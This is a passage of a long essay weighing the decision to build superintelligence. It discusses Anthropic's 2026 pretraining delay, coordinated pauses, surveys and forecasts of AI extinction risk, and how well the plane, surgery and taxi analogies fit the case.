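In late 2026, there was a real example of a leading company delaying on its own. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that companies needed to slow down.

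Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

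Anthropic's six-week delay probably postponed dangerous AI very little, because the company put off one training run and continued the rest of its research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model gives a median postponement of two to three days for dangerous capabilities, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

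Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the longer wait would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, and found that it would be 37 days with the 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day one. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

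If research cuts a 50 percent risk by 10 percent a year, three extra days bring it down to about 49.96 percent and 126 days to about 48 percent. Even the three days would be worth having on Bostrom's way of counting, because they would save an expected 3.5 million lives, compared with roughly 500,000 deaths from all causes in that time. The length of the delay also doesn't fully measure what Anthropic did. Six weeks spent on security could stop a theft, and six weeks of alignment work on the right system could achieve much more than an average six weeks. If progress were as fast as in Bostrom's windfall, those six weeks would cut the risk from 50 to about 44 percent.

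Häggström was unimpressed. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his analogy, Amodei proposed slowing to about 50, but the only sensible thing was to stop the car. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of models remain before Anthropic loses control, six waits of 14 days would gain less than three months.

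The fog comparison is better than the plane in one respect, because a driver can choose a speed. If the driver could not see the edge in time at any speed, stopping is clearly right. If driving slowly would leave enough time to brake, slowing down might be enough. So the two men disagree partly about whether people would notice the danger before it was too late. The comparison also has only one car, while the AI race has several participants. If one stops, the others can carry on, and everyone on Earth is exposed to the danger from each of them.

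Häggström knows this and thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. He supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", in the hope that stopping would also make others take notice. Nobody has tried it, so its effect on rivals is unknown. A Fudan University account of one proposal for a joint pause gives the usual objection that a laboratory stopping alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims.

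### Waiting together

A delay that all the leading developers observed would avoid that objection and could last much longer, because nobody would have to end it to keep up. Anthropic has suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the company said this would require the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that companies must use the extra time to put serious controls in place. Bostrom describes a limited version, in which the United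 States and China both suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

How long such a delay should last depends on the speed of safety research, about which Amodei and Lifland of the AI Futures Project disagree. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. They disagree about *g* in the stopping rule. To bring a 50 percent risk down to 1 percent in two years, researchers would have to cut it by 86 percent a year. At 10 percent a year, the same reduction would take 37 years.

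There may be little time to arrange any of this. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed it down. Arms-control treaties can take years to negotiate. Lifland therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first and negotiate during the pause, both to gain time and to convince China that it is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume research, as slowly as they could without losing.

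## Whether the odds are known

Calculations about when to launch superintelligence need a figure for the risk, such as 50 percent. A player of Russian roulette knows the figure, because the revolver has six chambers and one round. A heart surgeon can estimate it from records of earlier operations, and an insurer can estimate it from records of house fires. There are no such records for superintelligence, so any figure for its risk has to come from somewhere else.

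### Risk, uncertainty and ambiguity

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk means that people can work out the odds from the set-up, as with dice, or from a long record. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst, but knows roughly how many will and can add the loss to the price. Uncertainty means that the case is too unlike earlier ones for any record to apply, so people have only their judgement. The launch of a superintelligence falls under uncertainty.

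Economists often call uncertainty about the odds *ambiguity*. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an experiment in which many people treat it differently from ordinary risk. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet pays $100.

| Bet | Winning balls | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | One in three |
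| Black | 0 to 60 | Unknown |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | Unknown |
| Black or yellow | 60 | Two in three |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Let *b* be the number of black balls a person expects. Preferring red to black makes sense only if *b* is below 30. "Black or yellow" wins on 60 balls and "red or yellow" wins on 30 + (60 − *b*) = 90 − *b*, so preferring "black or yellow" makes sense only if *b* is above 30. No value of *b* fits both choices. People who choose this way are avoiding the bets with unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion.

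The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied that a bettor can remove the ambiguity by flipping a coin. If the bettor chooses black on heads and yellow on tails, the chance of winning is exactly one in three whatever the mix of black and yellow, the same as for red. But this works only when there are two opposite bets on the same unknown, and a launch of superintelligence has no opposite bet.

### Where the plane's 10 percent came from

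The 10 percent in the plane comparison is a summary of opinions, not a known risk. It comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine-learning conferences in 2021. It received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

Each person saw only some of the questions. One asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent. Only 162 people answered that question, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports a repeat of the survey. Another 149 people were asked how likely AI advances were to cause the same outcome in any way, and their median answer was 5 percent. This is odd because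 the broader question includes loss of control, so its answer should be at least as high. AI Impacts suggested that the two random groups might simply have differed, or that the more specific story might have seemed more believable.

A larger group of 559 people assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent, but 48 percent of the group gave it at least 10 percent, and 25 percent gave it zero.

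Harari and colleagues therefore had grounds for saying that about half of those surveyed saw a risk of 10 percent or more. Harris was less precise in a presentation quoted in BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers*. He said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of humans going extinct because they cannot control AI. His claim omits disempowerment, which the survey question also covered, and it generalizes to AI researchers from the 162 people who answered that question, under 4 percent of those contacted.

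The plane story also differs from the survey in who gave the estimates and what they estimated. Engineers who built a plane know that particular plane, but the survey respondents were researchers from across machine learning, and nobody had built the system they were assessing. Passengers want to know the chance of a crash if the plane takes off. The medians of 5 and 10 percent were for the overall chance, which includes the possibility that nobody ever builds such a system. Someone who thought there was an even chance of anyone building it, and a 20 percent risk if they did, would have answered 10 percent. The comparison may therefore understate how dangerous some respondents thought building the system would be.

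The plane comparison also leaves out the good outcomes the researchers expected. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, the average respondent gave a 24 percent chance to an extremely good outcome and 14 percent to an extremely bad one. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, which calls the plane comparison misleading, counts 110 people who thought an extremely good outcome was at least 50 percent likely.

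### Later surveys and forecasts

The earlier result was not an accident of a small sample, since the repeat survey in October 2023 had 2,778 participants and the medians for the two extinction questions were again 10 and 5 percent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome like extinction.

Critics questioned whether the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she speculated that such surveys attract people with less email to answer or a stronger wish to be heard. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it does not rule out that more worried people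 within each group were more likely to reply.

The choice of respondents can affect the answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a self-selected audience at Harvard answered a similar question, and the median answer fell between 40 and 60 percent.

Other estimates come from more systematic forecasting. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in forecasting, tried to persuade one another. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust its numbers. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports a newer figure from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. The institute also surveys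 a standing panel of AI experts and published their views on catastrophe in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Late 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| 661 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through loss of control | 10% (median) |
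| 1,321 AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI advances | 5% (median) |
| Metaculus users | March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | About 3% (mean) |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |

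The 10 percent in the last row differs from the 10 percent in the plane analogy. It is the chance of a disaster that could leave most people alive, assuming AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

Some researchers at the leading companies now publicly give high odds of human extinction. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Neel Nanda of DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano spoke of a coin flip in November 2026. That September he had given no number, writing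 instead of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

Opinion about what to do may also have shifted. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports that more than half the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, only about 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic, though the question was different.

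### What a single figure leaves out

Suppose ten engineers each put the chance that a plane will crash at 10 percent. For a second plane, nine engineers say 1 percent and the tenth says 91 percent. The average is 10 percent for both planes, but passengers on the second should ask the tenth engineer for her reasons. She may have seen a crack in the wing, or she may be wrong.

Opinions about AI vary even more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Yampolskiy's estimate of 99 percent and the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that the risk is effectively zero. Its own survey found that many experts highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Their estimates may deserve less weight. But people often study a danger because they already fear it, so those who know the arguments best are not a neutral sample.

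A median also doesn't show how unsure each person is. One expert may say 10 percent after years of study and another as a guess. Discussion might bring the estimates closer together, but few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* mentions a related study in which college graduates gave estimates that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how researchers asked.

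Finally, a forecast may already assume that people will take precautions. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compared AI with asteroids. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies try to make it controllable as part of making a useful product. If a forecaster puts the risk at 3 percent because she expects governments to step in, it would be a mistake to conclude from her low figure that they don't need to.

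### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. They see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do with accidents, but superintelligence has no suitable reference class. The second is to use theory. Asteroids' size is related to how often they hit, so astronomers can learn something about large impacts nobody has seen from thousands of small ones. AI has no comparable theory. The third is personal judgement, and in the tournament those estimates differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

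A forecaster's record doesn't help much with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Someone who forecasts elections well could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously without anyone being able to tell.

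They suspect that the AI figures are too high, partly because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it. They conclude that governments should not restrict AI development because of such figures, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They do not object to forecasting in general. Narayanan co-wrote *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which collects monthly forecasts that people can check from 339 experts on AI's abilities, adoption and effects.

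For anyone who decides by average outcomes, a decision does imply something about the probability, as the usual reply holds, but only that the risk is on one side of a threshold. A government that decides this way and permits a launch acts as if the risk were below its threshold, whether or not it names a number. If the threshold is 33 percent, officials don't need to know whether the risk is 1 percent or 10.

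Rough figures can therefore be good enough to make a decision. The tournament's medians, 0.38 percent and 3 percent, are both far below the 97 percent threshold in Bostrom's simplest model. They are also far above one in 35,000, the threshold in the earlier illustration of a new model that saves each person ten hours. But they fall on opposite sides of the 2 percent that Aaronson would accept. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in cases like this, where the decision depends on which guess is right.

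Another reader told them that uncertainty was a problem for their own argument too. They had written that restrictions were likely to increase existential risk, which is hard to support if nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to do some good if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high. The question is fair because a policy suited only to a negligible risk also relies on a forecast.

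### One gamble or many

For a single gamble, someone who goes by average results has no reason to care whether the odds are known. A passenger has a one-in-ten chance of dying on a plane with a known 10 percent chance of crashing, and the same chance on a plane whose risk is equally likely to be zero or 20 percent. Anyone who refuses the first plane should therefore refuse the second.

Repetition changes this. As an illustration, suppose people take ten flights. With a known 10 percent risk each time, the chance of surviving all ten is

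0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

If there is an even chance that the risk is zero on every flight or 20 percent on every flight, it is

½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The chance is higher because each safe landing is evidence that the plane's risk is zero. After ten landings, the probability of that has risen from 50 to about 90 percent.

The same applies to the earlier example of 35 AI releases. If each release carries a known 2 percent risk, humanity survives them all with probability 0.49. If the risk is equally likely to be zero for all of them or 4 percent for each, that probability is 0.62. But surviving the early releases is weaker evidence that later ones are safe if each model is more capable than the last.

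Unknown odds also make it more valuable to learn before acting. In the earlier example, an AI system was equally likely to be safe or to have a 60 percent chance of killing everyone. Finding out which before deciding whether to launch added eight years to the average life. If people already knew that the risk was exactly 30 percent, launching would give them the same 42 years on average, but testing first would not add any.

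The passengers on the ten flights can learn about their plane only by risking their lives. Unknown odds are a reason to delay a launch only if research or tests can reveal the danger more safely than launching would.

### Which way does ambiguity push?

People who dislike ambiguity may feel that unknown odds alone are a reason for restraint. They can apply that dislike by judging each option by its worst plausible odds. This favours restraint for someone comparing a launch with an ordinary lifespan, because actuaries know far more about lifespans than anyone knows about superintelligence.

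Comparing worst cases can favour a launch when the risk without it is even less certain. Suppose a launch has between an 8 and a 12 percent chance of wiping out humanity, and would remove every other threat if humanity survived. Without the launch, those threats have between a 0.1 and a 15 percent chance of wiping out humanity this century. Refusing is safer by the midpoints, at about 7.5 percent against 10, but launching is safer by the worst cases, at 12 percent against 15. If the range for a launch were 1 to 20 percent instead, the worst cases would favour refusing.

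The baseline is also uncertain in reality. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel attributes about two-thirds of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI and so the remaining third to everything else. That remainder includes engineered pandemics, which, like AI, have no long record from which to estimate the risk.

The benefits are just as hard to predict. If a successful launch is equally likely to give people 60 or 1,400 more years, the average is 730, and the highest acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest model is about 95 percent. For someone who goes by averages, an even chance of enormous benefits therefore justifies almost as much risk as a certainty of them. Someone who goes by the worst case would count only the 60 years and accept a risk of up to 33 percent. So "nobody knows" supports neither side until someone says which quantity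 is unknown and how the decision depends on it.

### Who should have to show that the risk is small?

When nobody can establish the size of a risk, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof. Hunt and Yampolskiy place it on AI companies, citing the precautionary principle, which requires positive proof that a new technology is safe before anyone uses it. Häggström also thinks developers should bear the burden. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, because they believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

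Either rule can decide the outcome without anyone learning more about AI. Hunt and Yampolskiy believe that nobody can control an AI that can improve itself, so no company building one could ever meet their standard. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late". So people who are right to want restrictions might be unable to prove it in time.

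Other fields assign the burden of proof according to who holds the evidence and which mistake is worse. Prosecutors have to prove guilt because jailing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe because they can run the trials, and patients would suffer if the companies were wrong. AI companies are more like drug companies, since they have the models and expose other people to the danger. The argument from freedom also applies to AI companies, because a launch would impose a risk on billions of people who could reasonably disagree with the company about its safety.

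*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey that found 94 percent of Australians expect AI to meet the safety standards of aviation. The "4,000 times" in the title is weaker evidence, because it comes from comparing aviation's long accident record with experts' assessments of AI.

Companies have released models on evidence of safety that falls far short of proof. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it wrote in its technical report that the model was "probably not yet capable of" replicating and gathering resources on its own. As Häggström points out, OpenAI added that "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". He also argues that testers cannot try every situation a model will meet.

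Requiring certainty would amount to a permanent ban, and people would die as a result if superintelligence could have cured their diseases. A more workable rule would require stronger evidence for steps that are harder to undo. A company would need much stronger evidence to launch a system that nobody could switch off than to release a slightly better version of an existing model. A government would need little evidence to impose a six-week pause but a great deal to impose a permanent ban.

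## Applying the five tests to the rival comparisons

The table below compares the five everyday analogies with the decision to build superintelligence. "Only if" marks a match that depends on an assumption someone could reject. The fire insurance row covers safety research instead, because people used that analogy to argue for the research, not for or against building superintelligence.

| Comparison | Baseline | Recovery from the loss | Who bears the risk and who agrees | Waiting | Odds |
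|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Only if people lose little by not building superintelligence | Only if extinction is no worse than the deaths of everyone alive | Only if sharing the danger matters and consent doesn't | No: passengers board now or stay behind | Only if AI researchers can judge the risk as well as engineers can judge their own plane |
| Russian roulette | Only if people lose little by not building it | Only if extinction is no worse than those deaths | No: the player risks one life, by choice | No: the gun gets no safer | No: one in six |
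| Taxi | Only if people lose little by not building it | Only if extinction is no worse than those deaths | Only if sharing the danger matters and consent doesn't | Only if delay makes a launch safe | No: 1 percent |
| Fire insurance | Only if companies will go on building | No: the owner survives to rebuild | No: each household decides for itself | Yes: protection has to come before the fire | No: insurers have records |
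| Surgery | Only if the patient is each living person and success would cure them | Only if extinction is no worse than those deaths | No: the patient risks one life and agrees to it | Only if research lowers the risk and rivals hold off | No: surgeons have records |

No comparison matches on every test. The only plain "yes" belongs to fire insurance, which is about a different decision.

The plane and the operation have the same entry in the recovery column, so the baseline column is more useful for choosing between them. The plane, the revolver and the taxi fit if the world without superintelligence is about as safe as an airport terminal, and the operation fits if that world is deadly. That world may be safe for humanity as a whole but deadly for nearly everyone now alive, so a judge has to decide whose prospects count before deciding which comparison fits.

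A mismatch can also strengthen a comparison. The plane comparison supports refusing the risk. Extinction is worse than a crash, and nobody has asked most of the people AI would endanger, so both differences add to the case for refusing. The same differences weaken the operation comparison, which supports accepting the risk. One of Bostrom's readers objected that if this operation fails, it also kills everyone else now living and prevents all later generations, whereas ordinary surgery affects only the person who chooses it.

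The baseline, together with the size of the benefit, is the main difference that favours going ahead, and it can outweigh the others. It outweighed them in the example of the doubtful flight once the passengers were dying and their only cure was at the destination.

### Repairing the operation

Surgery comes closest to matching the baseline for people now alive, so it is a natural case to alter until it fits on the other tests too. In *The Logic of Inference of Thought Experiments in Political Theory*, Blau recommends treating an invented case like a controlled experiment by changing one variable at a time, holding the rest constant and looking for interaction effects, where one change matters only in combination with another. The numbers below are illustrative.

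Suppose a patient has six months to live. An operation has a 10 percent chance of killing him and will otherwise give him ten good years. Most people would tell him to have it.

If everyone in the world had the same disease, and a single operation would either cure or kill them all, the case for operating would be stronger. Humanity would be gone in six months without it, so even a 90 percent chance of failure would be worth accepting. Anyone who believes that people should never gamble with extinction has to explain why they shouldn't gamble in this case.

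People with ordinary ageing have children before they die, so a closer analogy is a disease that progresses more slowly. The patients have 40 years left on average, the cure would give them 1,400, and new generations replace the dead. Patients who count only their own years should still accept the operation, since a 90 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 1,260 on average. Those who mainly want humanity to continue should refuse, unless something else is about as likely to end humanity. Slowing the disease turns this second group against the operation, which adding eight billion patients did not do.

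Next, suppose the surgeon has asked almost none of the patients. The odds haven't changed, so the operation is as good or bad a bet for each patient as before. But the surgeon no longer has permission, and these patients are awake and have decades to answer. Some may not want the cure. One of Bostrom's readers pointed out that societies give extreme longevity no priority. Another thought many religious or conservative people might find the prospect of biological immortality almost as unwelcome as the end of humanity. An ordinary surgeon can send such people home, but this one has to treat everybody or nobody. If enough patients agreed, operating might become acceptable again. We can't learn from ordinary medicine how many would be enough, because surgeons don't need a majority.

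If a better method may be on its way, patients with the slower disease can wait a year for it, which they couldn't do when everyone had six months to live. At the death rate in Bostrom's model, patients who only want to live through a successful operation should wait a year if that would cut the operation's risk from 10 percent to below about 7.7 percent.

People should wait much longer if they care even moderately about later generations. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated one of its cases, in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. People who consider only themselves should wait eight months, which gives them 1,120 years of life on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for future generations, they would wait 11 years and could still expect 1,008 years of life. The risk would by then have fallen to about 6 percent.

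A competing surgeon can reverse that advice. Suppose she may operate on everyone first, at a 20 percent risk, and that whoever operates first determines the outcome. If the careful surgeon waits a year, his own risk will fall from 10 to 5 percent. Leaving aside deaths during the year, he should wait if the chance of her going first is below one in three, and otherwise operate today. This is an interaction effect, since the rival changes the advice about waiting only when waiting would lower his risk. Competition can even persuade a surgeon who thinks nobody should operate to do so himself, because he may prefer his own 10 percent risk to her 20. The right advice now also depends on who is asking, since a hospital director who could stop them both would have no such reason to hurry.

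Finally, suppose the doctors' estimates of the risk run from 1 to 95 percent. If the choice is now or never, patients who value all their years equally could accept even the highest estimate, because their threshold is 97 percent. The threshold drops to 44 percent for patients who discount later years at 3 percent a year, and the estimates fall on both sides of it. Patients who think chiefly of humanity might accept a risk of no more than 1 or 2 percent, and only the most optimistic doctors put it that low. In a real hospital, estimates this far apart would show that nobody understood the procedure. The surgeon would cancel it and find out why the doctors disagreed, but a surgeon competing with a rival may not have time to do that.

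### Familiarity and fit

The case of the patient with six months to live is easy to judge, but humanity is not in his position. The crowd in the final version is much closer to it, but few people will have a firm opinion about that crowd unless they already have one about AI. People can judge the first case because they know about hospitals, and each repair to the analogy made that knowledge less relevant. Dowding (2022) writes in *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* that an analogy too close to its target "cannot serve much of a purpose".

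Thomson had the same difficulty with her violinist. The person attached to him has been kidnapped, which fits pregnancy after rape better than pregnancy after consensual sex. Thomson invented further cases to cover other pregnancies. In one, "people-seeds" drift through the air and take root in the carpet if a window screen is defective. This case fits those pregnancies better, but it is harder to judge. Dowding asks whether the things growing in the carpet are more like people or plants.

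The reader who proposed the comparison with killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years found it hard to have any intuition about Bostrom's launch times, because the situation is so far from experience. He therefore replaced the gamble with a certain killing, which has historical precedents. If Bostrom is right that such a killing differs morally from allowing technology to progress, the substitute was easier to judge partly because it changed something morally relevant.

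Philosophers disagree about how far to trust judgements about strange invented cases. Dowding defends such cases, and assesses them with two ideas from experimental science. A case has internal validity if people can trust their judgement about the case itself, and external validity if that judgement carries over to other cases. He thinks fantastic cases have serious problems of both kinds because so much about them is left unspecified, but he doesn't think these problems defeat the method. A case is normally one part of an argument, and people who react to it differently can discuss why.

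Dowding also values comparisons between similar cases. He cites experiments by Joshua Greene in which about four in five people approved of diverting a runaway trolley so that it would kill one person instead of five. In the cases that philosophers contrast with this one, fewer than a third approved of saving the five. People who disagree about each case can still ask what explains the drop. The repaired operation is most useful for this kind of comparison, because it shows which changes alter the verdict, even for readers with no firm view of the final version.

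Wilson, in *Thought Experiments, Experience, and Ethical Insight*, is more sceptical and doubts that thinking hard about runaway trolleys helps people make wise decisions in the real world. Some defenders reply that thought experiments teach ethics the way fiction does. Wilson answers that literature gives ethical insight by creating rich worlds of experience, which thought experiments typically lack. His objection applies fully to the hospital with eight billion patients, because that comparison supplies a few numbers but none of this experience.

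Walsh (2020), in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, takes a position between them, that whether an impossible case counts depends on the argument. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that even an impossible case may test a moral principle. But Walsh points out that one of Parfit's best-known arguments works only if impossible cases don't count. Parfit described a 14-year-old girl who has a child and gives him a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so Parfit concluded that she had not made this one worse off. Walsh imagines that women could delay a pregnancy for years, as kangaroos can for a time. The girl could then have had the same child later, and by having him at 14 she would have harmed him. This shows that Parfit's conclusion depends on human biology, but not that a real 14-year-old harms her child.

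Walsh's distinction applies well to the repaired operation. The world in which everyone has six months to live is a fair test of a principle meant to cover every possible case, such as "never gamble with extinction". It doesn't show what people should do about AI, because they don't have six months to live. The dispute about method continues, and Walsh (2026) returned to the complaint that moral philosophers neglect both kinds of validity in *Internal Validity, External Validity and the Evaluation of Thought Experiments*.

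Dowding also warns that the order in which someone changes a case can affect their final judgement. A judge can check for this by reversing the order, starting with a procedure that some doctors think is 95 percent likely to kill everyone and that hardly anyone has agreed to. Most people will refuse it, and many may still refuse after learning that all the patients are ageing. Someone who starts with the case of the dying man may end up accepting the same procedure. If the two orders lead to different verdicts, neither verdict deserves much confidence.

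### How the tests go wrong

An advocate can choose the tests after seeing which ones a favourite comparison will pass. The sign of this is a list on which the favourite never does badly. Bostrom lists things the patient should weigh, such as tolerance for risk and the prospect of a more skilful surgeon, but leaves out consent and the deaths of other people. Häggström lists differences between the taxi and AI but leaves out the baseline. Each man omitted the feature on which his own comparison is weakest, though not necessarily on purpose. The five tests are open to the same suspicion, since anyone who writes such a list already knows the comparisons. Letting an opponent add a test is a simple safeguard.

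Counting matches as votes is another mistake. One difference in the baseline can matter more than everything else combined, so the plane and the taxi aren't better comparisons than the operation just because they each have four possible matches in the table and it has three. The plane, the revolver and the taxi also rely on the same assumption about the baseline, so they don't support it independently. The totals depend on how someone divides the tests, too. Ben, who favoured the operation in the earlier exchange, could put it ahead by replacing "baseline" with separate tests for ageing, cancer and heart disease.

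People can also treat a contested assumption as a fact and leave an "only if" in the table out of their conclusion. One of Bostrom's readers thought that someone who held a gun to a surgeon's head, and so stopped the surgeon from saving a patient, would be harming the patient. The reader said the same of a government that forcibly prevents AI companies from speeding up medical progress. The comparison assumes that the surgeon would have saved the patient, but people who want a pause believe that this surgeon might kill everyone in the hospital. The reader admitted in the same discussion that the case for going faster depended largely on the risk being low.

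The last mistake is to exchange criteria instead of cases. The discussion about the surgeon came close to this. Another reader had argued that delaying a cure does not harm anyone, since a cancer patient can sue the factory whose pollution caused the disease but not a scientist who retired a year before they would have discovered the cure. The first reader replied that what matters is whether someone dies, and that blocking progress by force is different from declining to contribute to it. The two had now proposed three criteria (the right to sue, the outcome and the use of force), each of which favoured the person who proposed it. A sign of this mistake is that someone introduces a new criterion as soon as the old one gives an unwelcome answer.

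But the same discussion also contained a good way to test a criterion, which is to look for a counterexample that people can judge whatever they think about AI. The second reader pointed out that a surgeon who walks away halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything, so force isn't the only thing that can turn a lost benefit into a harm.

### What a fair judge can report

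A judge who avoids these mistakes can still say which comparison suits which assumptions. Suppose someone counts only the lives of people now alive, expects the cure to reach all of them and sees no prospect of a safer launch. For that person, the operation is a reasonable guide to how much risk is worth taking, but not to who may take it. Someone who gives great weight to humanity's survival and thinks the other threats to it are small should respond to a 10 percent risk from AI as a passenger would to the doubtful plane.

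The judge can also report where the rival comparisons agree. A surgeon who operates today, when the patient could easily wait until next month for a far safer method, makes the same mistake as a taxi driver who won't wait for the drawbridge to come down. Both should also ask their patient or passenger first. People on opposite sides can therefore agree to wait while the risk is falling quickly and no rival is about to go ahead, and to use the time to ask those who would bear the risk. Their comparisons conflict once the risk stops falling at, say, 20 percent, because the dying patient should then have the operation but the passenger should still stay off the plane.

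## Whether direct models should replace analogies

To apply the five tests, people need to know a good deal about AI itself, such as how long they would live without superintelligence and how fast research is lowering the risk. Anyone who knew those things could calculate what to do without the plane and patient analogies. Matthew Barnett, who complained that people choose their analogies selectively, recommended something close to this. He wanted "detailed object-level arguments", meaning arguments about AI rather than something it resembles.

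One of his readers suggested a milder rule of thumb, that people may use analogies but should treat them as weak evidence, ranking below models and reference classes. Under this rule, people may answer one analogy with another, as long as both sides soon start asking how closely each one resembles AI. The reader also thought that analogies and reference classes differ only in degree, and that a comparison has a better claim to be a reference class if it is harder to counter with a rival comparison.

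Another reader objected that Barnett had offered no model or concrete prediction to replace the analogies. That was true of his post, but philosophers and economists have built several models of the choice, so we can see how well such models do.

### What a model adds

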